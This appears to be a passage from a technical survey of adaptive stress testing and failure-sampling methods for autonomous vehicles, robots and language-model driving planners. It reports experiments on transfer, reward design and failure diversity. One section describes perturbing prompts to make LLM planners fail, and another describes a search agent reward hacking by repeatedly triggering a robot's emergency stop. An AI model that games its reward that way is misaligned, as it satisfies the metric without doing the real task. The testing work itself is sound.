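The general solver converged after about 100 iterations, while the separate recurrent networks were still improving after 500. But those 500 iterations were split among 32 networks, about 16 each, so the separate networks had barely trained. The general solver would save more training on a finer grid, since three values per quantity would require 243 separate networks.

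All the test points lay inside the range used for training. The experiment therefore shows that a solver can handle starting conditions between those it was trained on, but it doesn't test conditions outside that range, such as a car approaching at twice the speed.

### Removing the distance hint

When Koren and Kochenderfer removed the distance hint in their 2020 crosswalk tests, only go-explore still found a crash in the longest version.

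Without a hint, the search resembles the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Go-explore had already done well on that game. It returns to situations it has already reached, so it can build on earlier exploration even when no reward indicates which direction is promising.

The experiment did not test whether anything learned in one scenario helps in another. Go-explore's second stage, the backward algorithm, can be more useful for such transfer. Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), reports that this stage can often make a crash path more likely, whichever reinforcement-learning method found it. It can also adapt a crash path to a different simulator.

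### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

A detailed simulator may take several seconds to compute one step, which makes a search of tens of thousands of steps very slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for a crash in a cheap simulator first and used it to guide the search in an expensive one:

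1. Run AST in the cheap simulator until it finds a crash.
2. Replay the disturbances in the expensive simulator to get a path there, even if it no longer ends in a crash.
3. Start training 10 steps before the end of this path. The solver may depart from the path, so it can find a crash that is similar but not identical.
4. After finding a crash, move the starting point back four steps and train again. If the solver reaches a set limit on training without a crash, move the starting point back anyway.
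5. After five such failures in a row, reject the original crash as an artefact of the cheap simulator. Otherwise, continue back to the beginning.

Working backwards along the path turns one long search into several short ones. By the time training reaches an early part of the path, the solver has already learned to cause a crash from the later part.

The researchers tried this on four versions of the crosswalk, each with a different gap between the two simulators. They either trained a new policy in the slower simulator or continued training the policy from the faster one there. The table gives the number of steps needed to find a crash.

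| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, new policy | Expensive steps, loaded policy | Expensive steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times longer | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No smoothing of the car's noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
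| No simulation of the car's laser sensor | 100,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 135,000 |

The method always needed fewer steps in the slow simulator than a direct search, but with a new policy it took more steps in total in three of the four tests. Whether it saves time depends on how much faster the fast simulator is. In the third test, 112,000 fast steps saved 26,200 slow ones, so a fast step would have to take less than about a quarter as long as a slow one, which is probably easy to achieve in practice. In a fifth test, on NVIDIA's DriveSim simulator, the method found a crash in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about nine seconds per step. No direct search was run for comparison, but at that speed 44,800 steps would take over four days.

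Loading the old policy worked best in the cases where it led to a crash. It was impossible in the laser test because the two simulators needed different numbers of disturbances. Koren and colleagues mention several other cases in which a loaded policy never found a crash but a new one did. They suspect that the loaded policy had already narrowed its choices too much in the simulator that needed less compute, and so no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the loaded policy first and starting again with a new one if it fails.

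A crash path can therefore still work after quite large changes to the simulator, provided the solver can alter it. The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The rejection rule is supposed to discard them with little computation, but all five tests ended in a real crash, so none measured how well the rule works. The method may also miss crashes that occur only in the slow simulator, since it looks for crashes similar to those found in the fast one. Koren and colleagues accept this when the goal is to find one instructive failure, but warn that it could seriously distort an estimate of the failure rate.

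### New versions of the agent

Developers change an agent many times before release, and a tester would like each search to benefit from the last. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested whether it could, using sequences of agents that improved from version to version and sequences of agents that were about equally good but failed in different ways.

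The experiments used a small grid, where the agent had to reach a goal without being caught, and a road, where a car had to yield to a pedestrian. The improving grid agents were 10 versions saved during reinforcement learning. The car followed fixed rules, so shrinking its blind spot from 30 to 6 degrees simulated improvement. In the sequence of different cars, the blind spot varied in direction and width.

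The simplest way to reuse a search is to take the network from the previous agent and retrain its last layer. The alternative, called attend, adapt and transfer, keeps the networks from all k earlier agents and trains a new one alongside them. Each network estimates the value Q of every possible disturbance in state s, and the method takes a weighted average:

Q(s) = w₀(s)Q₀(s) + w₁(s)Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s)Q_k(s).

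Here Q₀ is the new network, and the weights add up to 1. Because the weights depend on the state, the search can rely on an old solution where it still works and on the new network elsewhere. If no old solution helps, w₀ can rise towards 1.

Corso and Kochenderfer also added a learned translation before and after each old network. If the new grid is a mirror image of the old one, the old solution fails everywhere, but it works again if the translation reflects both the positions and the moves.

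The table compares each method with training from scratch. "Steps" are the training steps needed to get close to the best result from scratch.

| Sequence of agents | Last layer retrained | Weighted average | Weighted average with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, improving | Worse final result | Up to 50% fewer steps | Slightly smaller saving |
| Grid, different | Worse final result | More steps | Up to 50% fewer steps |
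| Car, improving | No worse | Over 90% fewer steps in some cases | Similar saving |
| Car, different | Worse final result | Some improvement | Larger improvement |

All the methods improved the search's early performance, but they did not guarantee a good final result. Retraining only the last layer usually ended with a worse result than training from scratch, perhaps because the earlier layers had learned features that suited only the old agent. Corso and Kochenderfer did not try retraining the whole network, which might have worked better. The weighted average without translation also did more harm than good when the grid agents differed too much, an effect known as negative transfer.

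For the improving agents, the head start from reuse shrank as they got better, so it was smallest for the strongest agents, which are the hardest to test.

From 30 cars that differed only in their blind spots, Corso and Kochenderfer picked nine that were different enough that the best search policy for one did badly against another. A policy that reliably causes crashes can therefore become ineffective when one part of the agent changes, even on the same road with the same pedestrian.

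The researchers kept the possible states, the disturbances and the reward the same throughout. They note that moving from a highway to an intersection could change the states and disturbances, so the old networks might not accept the new inputs.

### From two cars to five

Adding more cars to a scene quickly makes an exhaustive search impossible. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* rounds each car's position and speed to one of 900 states. Two cars have 810,000 combinations, which a computer can handle, but five have about 590 trillion. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer therefore split a five-car scene into four two-car problems, each with the agent and one other car, and combined the solutions.

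For each two-car problem, they calculated v(s), the probability that the agent will crash from state s. They worked backwards from crashes, a method called dynamic programming. A search can use v to choose a disturbance x with probability

p(x|s) × v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. Suppose that sudden braking has a probability of 1% and leads to a state with a 50% risk of a crash, while carrying on normally has a probability of 97.6% and leads to a 0.1% risk. The search then chooses braking about five times as often as carrying on. Over a whole episode, the intermediate values of v cancel, and each crash path occurs in proportion to its natural probability. The same v also works from any start that can lead to a crash, so the tester doesn't need a new search for each one.

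The agent had to turn left onto a busy road. Corso and his co-authors combined the four solutions with the same kind of weighted average they used in the tests on new versions of the agent. The average included a network trained from scratch on the full scene. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a crash.

| Method | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.8% | 0.11% |
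| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

The new method found crashes about 20 times as often as random testing with two cars and 200 times as often with five. It still had a lot of room for improvement, because with exact values of v, every episode that began where a crash was possible would have ended in a crash.

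The experiment has no version without the two-car solutions. The network trained from scratch might have done well without them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reusing them.

The testers also allowed only one of the four other cars to do something unexpected at each step. This cut the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28, but it excluded crashes that need two drivers to misbehave at once. These are the crashes that two-car problems are least able to represent.

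### New types of crash

In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a change of scenario. They took 10 types of crash from reports of real accidents involving autonomous vehicles, trained their method on eight and tested it on the other two. The agent used a camera and a laser sensor to detect obstacles, and braked if it predicted a collision.

For each crash type, SAVME learns which starting conditions and other scenario parameters tend to cause a failure. At the same time, it learns for all crash types together which of 16 simulator settings, including the simulation rate, shadows and the detail of the laser sensor, it can simplify without changing the outcome.

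During training, SAVME runs each test twice, once at full quality and once with simplified settings. The simplified settings succeed if the agent fails in both runs or in neither, and the simplified run stays within a time limit. SAVME counts the successes and failures for each setting and increasingly picks the values that have worked, while still trying others occasionally.

With a time limit of 30% of the full run, the trained method found almost 18 times as many failures per hour as random testing at full quality. The gain came in roughly equal parts because tests in the simplified simulator found a failure in 74% of cases instead of 17%, and because each run took a quarter of the time. With limits of 20% and 40%, the method found about 8 and 9 times as many failures.

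The 18-fold gain applies to the eight crash types used in training. For the two new types, Schlichting and colleagues kept the learned simulator settings but had to relearn the dangerous scenario parameters from scratch. They found 50% to 100% more failures this way than when they also relearned the settings.

SAVME therefore transferred knowledge about the simulator, not about how the agent fails. That knowledge is still useful and may be easier to transfer, because the agent's camera needs much the same image quality whether the other car is turning left or changing lanes. But two new crash types are a small sample, and an agent with different sensors might need different settings.

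### Reusing one adversary on new roads

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of a reused adversary in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained an adversary to control a car near the agent in city traffic, then kept the adversary fixed while they changed first the agent and then the traffic.

At each step, their method uses distances, speeds and angles relative to the agent to pick the car that poses the greatest threat. A neural network then generates that car's movements. To decide whether a crash is the agent's fault, the researchers replay it with a model of a careful driver controlling the braking instead of the agent. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the original crash to the agent.

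| Agent and traffic | Crashes attributed to the agent | Time steps with physically implausible driving by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, city | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| Similar agent, city | 87.8% | 0.04% |
| Less similar agent, city | 86.0% | 0.02% |
| Original agent, Chinese highway | 76.4% | 0.00% |
| Original agent, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 2.32% |

Changing the roads mattered much more than changing the agent, which made little difference. However, all three agents plan their movements with diffusion models, so they may share weaknesses. Even on roundabouts, the adversary scored higher than the 44.8% that the best of three competing methods scored in the city.

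The drop on roundabouts may come from the roads rather than from poor transfer. The careful driver can brake but not steer, and Xiao and colleagues point out that this makes crashes on curved roads look less avoidable. They did not train an adversary on roundabouts, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the roads. The percentages also describe only the crashes that occurred, so an adversary could cause half as many crashes on a new road and still get the same score.

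Other recent work still adapts the search to each setting. *ScenePilot* (2026) trains an adversary separately on each driving route, for 3,000 episodes per route. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) fine-tunes its generator of dangerous traffic against different driving policies.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, argue that test scenarios prepared in advance often work badly on an agent unlike the one used to prepare them. They train a failure predictor on a stand-in agent, then correct it with results from the agent being tested. A fixed share of tests uses random starting points, so the method can still find failures that the predictor rates as unlikely. They report that the method finds failures more efficiently across different systems.

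Robotics researchers have looked at a wider range of tasks. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) slightly changes the shapes of objects until a robot fails to handle them. The same procedure found failures in grasping, inserting parts and opening drawers, although the effort needed varied between tasks. This is good evidence that the procedure is general, but it doesn't show that failures found in grasping help to find failures in drawer-opening. *RoboMD* (2024) trains a failure-finder that can handle unseen conditions by representing them in a shared space of images and language. The paper leaves a general tester for robots that perform many tasks to future work.

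*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) avoids the problem of incompatible inputs in another way. Its tester, Alice, reads the robot's control program and records of its runs, looks for a weakness and changes the scene to expose it. Alice can also propose related tasks that the robot can't yet do. A tester that reads programs could in principle be used on any task with a readable program. However, the score for the proposed tasks measures how much the robot improves, not whether old findings speed up the search for new failures.

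### What transferred, and how far

None of these experiments trained a search on one task and measured whether it found failures faster on another. The closest were SAVME, which moved to new types of crash, and the test by Xiao and colleagues, which moved to new roads, but both kept driving as the task.

| What changed | Study | What was reused | Gain or result | Change of task tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
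| Starting conditions | Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019 | One solver for all starts | Likelier crashes, but at 25 of 32 points instead of 30 | No |
| Distance hint | Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020 | Nothing learned | A crash where two other solvers found none | No |
| Simulator | Koren and colleagues | Crash path, sometimes the policy | 56% to 95% fewer expensive steps with a new policy | No |
| Version of the agent | Corso and Kochenderfer | Networks from earlier agents | From over 90% fewer steps to more steps than starting again | No |
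| Number of cars | *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* | Two-car solutions | Crashes in 22% of episodes, against 0.11% for random testing | No |
| Type of crash | Schlichting and colleagues | Simulator settings | 50% to 100% more failures found | No, only new driving scenarios |
| Agent, then roads | Xiao and colleagues | One fixed adversary | Attributed crashes fell from 89% to 86% with a new agent and 58% on roundabouts | No, only new roads |
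| Robot's task | *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* | The search procedure | Failures found in all three tasks | Yes, but only for the procedure |

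## Reports of moving a method to a new system

Controlled experiments have rarely changed the task, but several teams have moved a search method to a quite different kind of system and described the work. A tester who does this may have to rebuild the simulator interface, the disturbance model, the reward, the solver or the definition of failure. Most of the teams changed AST's reward, although in theory it should need the least attention.

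### Software that answers only once

A flight management system guides an airliner between airports. Its trajectory predictor turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a predictor from a commercial system still in development.

AST normally sets disturbances one step at a time, but the predictor takes a whole route at once and returns a single answer. Running it again after each waypoint would have cost too much, so Moss and colleagues treated each waypoint as a step but ran the predictor only on complete routes. They changed the tree search to match, and made the reward episodic, which means that the search receives all of it at the end:

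- log p − d for a route without a failure,
- 100 × (log p − d) for a route with a failure.

Here p is the probability of the route and d is the miss distance, which is negative when the predictor fails and falls further as the error grows. The standard reward ranks failures only by likelihood, while this one also favours more severe failures.

As a side effect of the factor of 100, the search learns to avoid mild failures. If log p is −200, for example, a mild failure with d = −50 scores −15,000, while a safe route with d = 400 scores −600. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants to find only severe errors, but not to one who wants to find every kind.

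Moss and colleagues defined a failure as a turn whose stated length differs by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. An expert set the typical distance and direction between waypoints, and the wind model came from weather records.

In 5,000 runs each, AST found 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method 24 and random testing 5. But many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from each other, so the number of separate bugs may be small. The developers' usual test, which draws routes from a database of real airways, found no failures in 5,000 runs, and its largest error was about two inches by the formula for d. The failures therefore depend heavily on the expert's model of waypoints, which allows routes unlike those in the database.

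### Disturbances without a known probability

Du and Driggs-Campbell faced a harder modelling problem in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. Their agent was a neural network that drove on a three-lane highway by choosing one of five commands: change lanes left, change lanes right, accelerate, brake or carry on. The search chose one of the same five commands for each of the eight nearest cars, which allows 390,625 combinations at each step.

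They had no probabilities for these combinations of actions. Multiplying separate probabilities for each car would be wrong, because whether a driver brakes depends on what the others do. Earlier car tests used a distance measure in place of probability, but that measure works only with continuous quantities, such as acceleration, and not with a choice between braking and changing lanes.

They replaced the probability term with a score for how critical each state is, and tried two definitions. The first uses the agent's own estimates of future reward. A state is critical if the best action is estimated to earn much more than the average action, so that choosing at random would greatly reduce the expected reward.

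This definition measures how much the agent's choice matters, not how much danger it is in. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance, with cars on both sides. Carrying on is worth 10 and each of the other four actions is worth −10. The average is −6, so the state gets a high score of 16 although the car is safe. If a crash is unavoidable, all five actions are worth −10 and the score is zero.

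The second definition uses human judgement. People labelled states as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels from the agent's action, the other cars' actions and the agent's view of the road. When the network's predictions were uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead.

Du and Driggs-Campbell compared both definitions with a search that used only the distance hint. They measured the share of states in each crash path that broke a set of formal rules for safe driving. The first definition raised this share only slightly, while the human labels raised the median from 21% to 32% in one of two starting set-ups. The crash paths therefore contained more bad driving, but this doesn't show that the search found crashes faster. The search also no longer looks for the most likely failure, and a different kind of road would probably need new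 labels.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) kept the probability term without measuring real sensor noise. They tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. Their noise model was an upper limit on the errors an acceptable sensor could make, with a standard deviation along the road of one metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle. A truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, the probabilities no longer describe how often any real sensor makes each error.

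Random testing found no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the trained AST policy caused one in 94.6% of 300 runs. The truck was much harder to crash than the simple car-following model used in earlier AST experiments, which crashed in 40% of random runs. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point five metres either way, the policy still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance.

The solver needed tuning, however. Two of the four learning rates tested gave a failure rate of 96%, and the other two gave 3%. A team that had tried only one of the values that gave 3% might have concluded that AST hardly worked on commercial planners.

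### A worker who keeps stopping the robot

A poorly chosen reward can also make the search optimize for the wrong thing. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tested a mobile robot that carries parts across a factory floor. Its controller predicts where people will walk, and a laser scanner triggers an emergency stop if someone comes too close. The search controlled the speed and turning of a simulated worker, without modeling how likely each movement was.

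The robot and the worker started at right angles, face to face, or with the robot behind the worker. The testers tried each starting position with no scanner, with a scanner range of 1.25 metres, and with a range of 2 metres. They ran random testing and two versions of the search three times each on all nine combinations, for a total of 81 runs of up to 20,000 episodes. They excluded collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, because these did not reveal a flaw in the robot.

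The first version of the search added up a risk score over all time steps. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds, and being near the moving robot scored between 0 and 1. The search learned to make the worker step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. This is reward hacking, because the search earned a high reward without exposing a useful hazard. At a distance of one metre, about 270 time steps scored as much as the lowest-scoring collision, and a collision ended the episode, so the search could earn no more reward.

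Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended an episode if the worker stayed in the scanner's zone for too long without a collision. This reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. They then changed the reward to the highest risk score in the episode, given at the end. After that change, they saw no reward hacking, and the average run took 34 hours instead of 57.

The highway reward also increases with each dangerous step, but any episode without a crash gets an infinite penalty, so dangerous steps alone can't produce a high reward.

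| Method | Found more collisions than random testing | Kinds of collision found, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Search, summed risk | 19 of 27 comparisons | 61 |
| Search, highest risk | 24 of 27 comparisons | 62 |
| Random testing | – | 59 |

The 27 comparisons are presumably the nine combinations repeated three times each. The last column adds up the results for the nine combinations. Each combination allowed eight or nine kinds of collision, classified by features such as direction and speed. The search usually caused more collisions than random testing but found hardly any more kinds. Without the scanner, all three methods found every kind.

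Even random testing needed some adaptation. The random worker kept walking into walls, so the testers added a rule to steer it around obstacles.

### Planners built on language models

Chakraborty, Pohovey, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell had to redefine most of AST to test language models that make driving decisions. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025), the model reads a description of the traffic and picks one of the same five driving commands. The researchers froze the traffic at one moment and used the search to edit the description, so each search step was an edit rather than a moment in time.

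The search could edit the prompt in nine ways. It could add an instruction to drive cautiously or aggressively, remove one of four types of sensor reading, remove the worked examples, add sensor noise, or shuffle the details. Combining these edits allowed 240 different prompts. The model answered each prompt five times.

Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the set of failure states with a score for "undesirability". In two versions, the score measures how much the five answers disagree. In the third, it is higher when the chosen actions earn less reward in the driving simulator. The search's reward for each edit is the increase in this score, so the rewards along a path add up to the score of the final prompt. The reward has no probability term, although they suggest adding a penalty for removing sensors that seldom fail.

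Disagreement is not the same as failure. A model can give the same dangerous answer five times, or alternate between two safe ones.

The main experiment used 20 traffic situations and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far weaker than today's best. When the search covered every prompt, 46% of them produced at least three different answers, compared with 45% or 47%, depending on the depth limit, when it covered only about 60. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search is enough to describe a model's behaviour. But 60 prompts picked at random should also give about 46%, so by this measure the search was no better than chance at finding prompts that produce inconsistent answers.

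They also ran preliminary tests on a robot moving through a crowd and a spacecraft landing on the moon. They reused the general framework but wrote a new prompt generator and a new list of edits for each task. The crowd robot also needed a new measure of disagreement, because its answers were velocities instead of choices from a list. They call building each generator by hand "time-consuming", which supports Pang and colleagues' complaint about scenario-specific design.

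Applying a method to language models does not always require such a thorough redesign. *ASTPrompter* (2024), which looks for prompts that lead to unsafe text, keeps both a set of failures and a preference for likely wording.

### What the reports leave out

Teams seldom publish failed adaptations, but work on ships is a partial exception. An earlier version of AST, in which the search controlled one other ship, had found only near-collisions. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) let the search control two ships, used a solver with memory, and rewarded the search for steering the ships towards an interception without sharp changes of course. The search then caused a collision in 68 of 100 training situations.

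Sitorus and colleagues tested collision-avoidance software that could respond to only one ship at a time, so adding a second ship exploited a known weakness. Two solvers without memory still caused collisions in 58 and 54 situations, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for the improvement. The researchers made the other changes together, so the effect of each is unknown.

The table shows what each team kept or changed.

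| System | Simulator interface | Disturbances | Reward | Solver | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path predictor | Runs once per route | Waypoints and wind, with probabilities | Paid at the end, adds severity | Tree search, modified | Wrong turn length |
| Highway driver | Standard | Commands to eight cars, no probabilities | Danger score from human labels | Tree search, kept | Collision |
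| Commercial truck | New message link | Position errors, upper-limit model | Kept | Deep learning, retuned | Collision |
| Factory robot | New link to controller | Worker's movements, no probabilities | Highest risk score | Standard deep learning | Collision that reveals a flaw in the robot |
| Language-model planner | Frozen at one moment | Prompt edits, no probabilities | Increase in undesirability | Tree search, kept | Replaced by a score |
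| Ship | New wrapper | Waypoints for two ships | Interception and smooth steering | Deep learning with memory | Collision or long deviation from route |

Five of these teams started from AST, and only the truck team kept AST's reward. The reward may need changing less often than in these reports, because researchers have little reason to publish an adaptation that needed no new ideas.

*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) treats AST's spread from aircraft to cars, ships and language models as a sign of its adaptability. These uses show that specialists can adapt AST to very different systems, but not how much work this took or how many other teams gave up.

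None of the six reports measures engineering hours. The truck team reports that training AST took about nine hours on a machine that cost $1.20 an hour, or roughly $11 in total. The staff time for building the message link, choosing the noise model and tuning the solver probably cost far more. To test Pang and colleagues' complaint properly, teams of similar skill would have to adapt AST and a fuzzer to the same unfamiliar system and record their hours.

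## Experiments on finding different kinds of failure

Pang and colleagues complain that these methods find one crash path instead of many. Their criticism applies even when the agent, simulator and task stay the same. To check it, a tester needs a rule for deciding when two crashes are different, and the rules in use often give conflicting results. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into classes they had defined by hand, but most of the experiments below use automatic methods to count different crashes.

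### Three ways to count crashes

1. Count the occupied cells of a grid. The tester picks a few quantities that describe the agent's state or behaviour, divides their ranges into cells, and counts the cells that contain at least one crash.
2. Count clusters of test inputs. An algorithm groups similar starting conditions, whatever the agent did afterwards.
3. Count clusters of trajectories. An algorithm groups similar records of what happened during each crash.

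Suppose a search finds these six crashes at a crosswalk, with speeds in metres per second:

| Crash | Starting speed | Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | None | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.2 | None | 8.2 |
| 3 | 8.1 | Late | 3.0 |
| 4 | 14.0 | None | 14.0 |
| 5 | 14.1 | Starts, then stops | 9.0 |
| 6 | 14.2 | Late | 6.0 |

The starting speeds form two clusters, one near 8 and one near 14, and the braking records form three clusters. If the tester divides impact speed into cells, the crashes occupy five cells when each is 1 metre per second wide, four when each is 2 metres per second wide, and three when each is 5 metres per second wide.

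Clustering results also depend on the settings. *The Pursuit of Diversity* adds a cluster only if doing so improves a standard measure of cluster separation by at least 20%. A lower threshold could split the same crashes into more kinds.

Trajectory clusters come closest to failure modes because they reflect what the agent did, but they don't identify causes. The car might fail to brake in crash 1 because of a sensor error and in crash 4 because it misjudged the pedestrian's path, so one cluster would contain two faults for an engineer to repair.

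### Rewarding unfamiliar crash paths

Adaptive stress testing tends to return near-copies of the same crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this by changing the reward. A path that reaches a crash normally receives 0, but in their version it receives γ times its average distance from the best crash paths found so far. To measure the distance between two paths, they cut each into n segments, find the average position in each segment, and average the distances between matching positions.

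A crash path's total reward is γ times its distance from the earlier paths, minus the total Mahalanobis distance of its disturbances. With γ at 10, an extra metre of average separation offsets 10 extra units of Mahalanobis distance. By choosing γ, the tester decides how much likelihood to give up for variety.

Corso and colleagues tested this in a scenario where two cars, one behind the other, approach a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. They ran a tree search with each reward, using the same number of iterations and a target of 25 failures.

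| Kind of failure | Standard reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian gets too close to the first car | 25 | 15 |
| First car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the standard reward, the first car typically stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian ran towards it, so the car could not have prevented the collision. The two new kinds of failure point to possible faults in the driving software. This is a clear improvement from a small change, but it was shown in only one scenario. Corso and colleagues report no likelihoods for the paths, so we can't tell whether the new failures are much less likely.

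Most of the failures were still the same kind as before, probably because the reward measures how far apart the paths are on the road, not whether the failures have different causes. For example, two pedestrians who run at the stopped car from opposite sides follow very different paths, but the failures have the same cause.

Another experiment used a reward for crashes that were the car's fault, as judged by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper braking. A crash counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the episode. In most of the crashes found with this reward, the car had broken the rules for over a quarter of the time steps, whereas the standard reward mostly produced crashes that were not the car's fault. Crashes found this way are more useful, but not necessarily more varied.

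The distance reward needs only positions, so it should carry over to other vehicles and mobile robots with little work. The blame reward applies only to traffic, and the tester must set limits for acceleration, braking and reaction time.

### Sampling from the failure distribution

Another approach is to sample from the whole distribution over failures instead of looking for its peak. In the earlier two-mode example, sampling would usually return mode B, which a perfect AST solver misses.

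Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, do this with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise into a realistic sample by removing the noise in small steps. Here each sample is a full sequence of disturbances. The model also takes a target robustness, which says how close to failure the episode should come. Training works as follows:

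1. Draw disturbance sequences from their natural distribution, simulate them and record the robustness of each.
2. Train the model on these sequences, and set a threshold that separates the half closest to failure from the rest.
3. Ask the model for new sequences, with targets spread evenly between the threshold and failure, and simulate them.
4. Add the results to the data, lower the threshold to match the new sequences, and retrain the model on those below the threshold.
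5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

The model can therefore learn from near misses, then from closer ones, without a supply of crashes at the start. The researchers ran 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem, in batches of 10,000.

The experiments tested the sampler on a toy problem with two random numbers and on four control problems with up to 1,200 random numbers. The control problems were balancing a pendulum, driving a car at an intersection, landing a lunar lander, and keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground. All four controllers followed hand-written rules, so these results don't show how well the method works on trained agents. The baselines were AST with deep reinforcement learning and a cross-entropy method that fits two bell-shaped distributions to the failures. All methods had the same number of simulations.

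Delecki and colleagues first collected 1,000 real failures per problem by random testing, which took 2 billion simulations and 520 processor-days for the lander. Their main measure of variety was coverage, the share of these failures that have at least one generated sample close by. The failure rate is the share of generated samples that cause a failure.

| Problem | Method | Coverage | Failure rate |
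|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 88% | 67% |
| Lunar lander | AST | 3% | 91% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | – | 0% |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 98% | 69% |
| F-16 | AST | 0.2% | 41% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 34% | 42% |

These large differences don't mean that the sampler found many more failure modes. The toy problem, the pendulum and the lander each have two modes, such as the pendulum falling left or right, and the sampler recovered both every time. The researchers' 2023 methods needed several runs to do this. The researchers found no separate modes in the intersection or F-16 problems, so these tests don't show that the sampler can recover five or ten modes.

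The F-16 result also shows that a method can have low coverage without missing a failure mode. The failures there seem to form a single group, but AST covered only 0.2% of them, presumably because its objective led it to generate almost the same path each time.

Unlike the distance reward, the sampler needs no definition of what makes two crashes different. The tester still has to supply a disturbance model and a robustness score, which AST with a hint also requires. The disturbance model matters more for the sampler, because it determines how often each kind of failure appears.

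### A separate model for each road

The 2024 sampler works from one fixed starting state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any starting positions and speeds at a four-way intersection. The agent, a standard car-following model, arrives from the south, and one other car arrives from any of the four roads. The diffusion model generates errors in the agent's sensor readings of the other car.

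Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each road the other car could come from. They expected the four cases to have very different failure distributions.

| Other car comes from | Failure rate: random | Failure rate: diffusion | Failure rate: cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21% | 0% | 80% | – |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 1.3% | 90% | 48% |
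| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 78% | 38% |

The diffusion model covered more of the failures in every case, but its advantage over random testing varied widely. It caused failures about 150,000 times as often as random testing when the other car came from the south, and only six times as often when it came from the north. The north model also took the longest to train, at 90 hours, compared with 16 for the south. Random testing might be the better choice for the north unless the tester needs a very large number of crashes.

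The clearest evidence of scenario dependence comes from a follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025). The researchers first tried to train one model for all four roads. Failures involving cars from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model overlooked those involving cars from the other roads, so the researchers went back to four models.

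Better training would not entirely solve this. If the other car is equally likely to come from each road, the failure rates in the table imply that 87% of crashes involve a car from the north and 0.2% a car from the south. Even a perfect sampler would return a crash from the south only about once in 600 samples, because it samples failures in proportion to how often they occur. Using separate models for different situations produces more samples of rare failures, but the tester must already know how to divide up the situations.

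### Keeping the worst run in each cell

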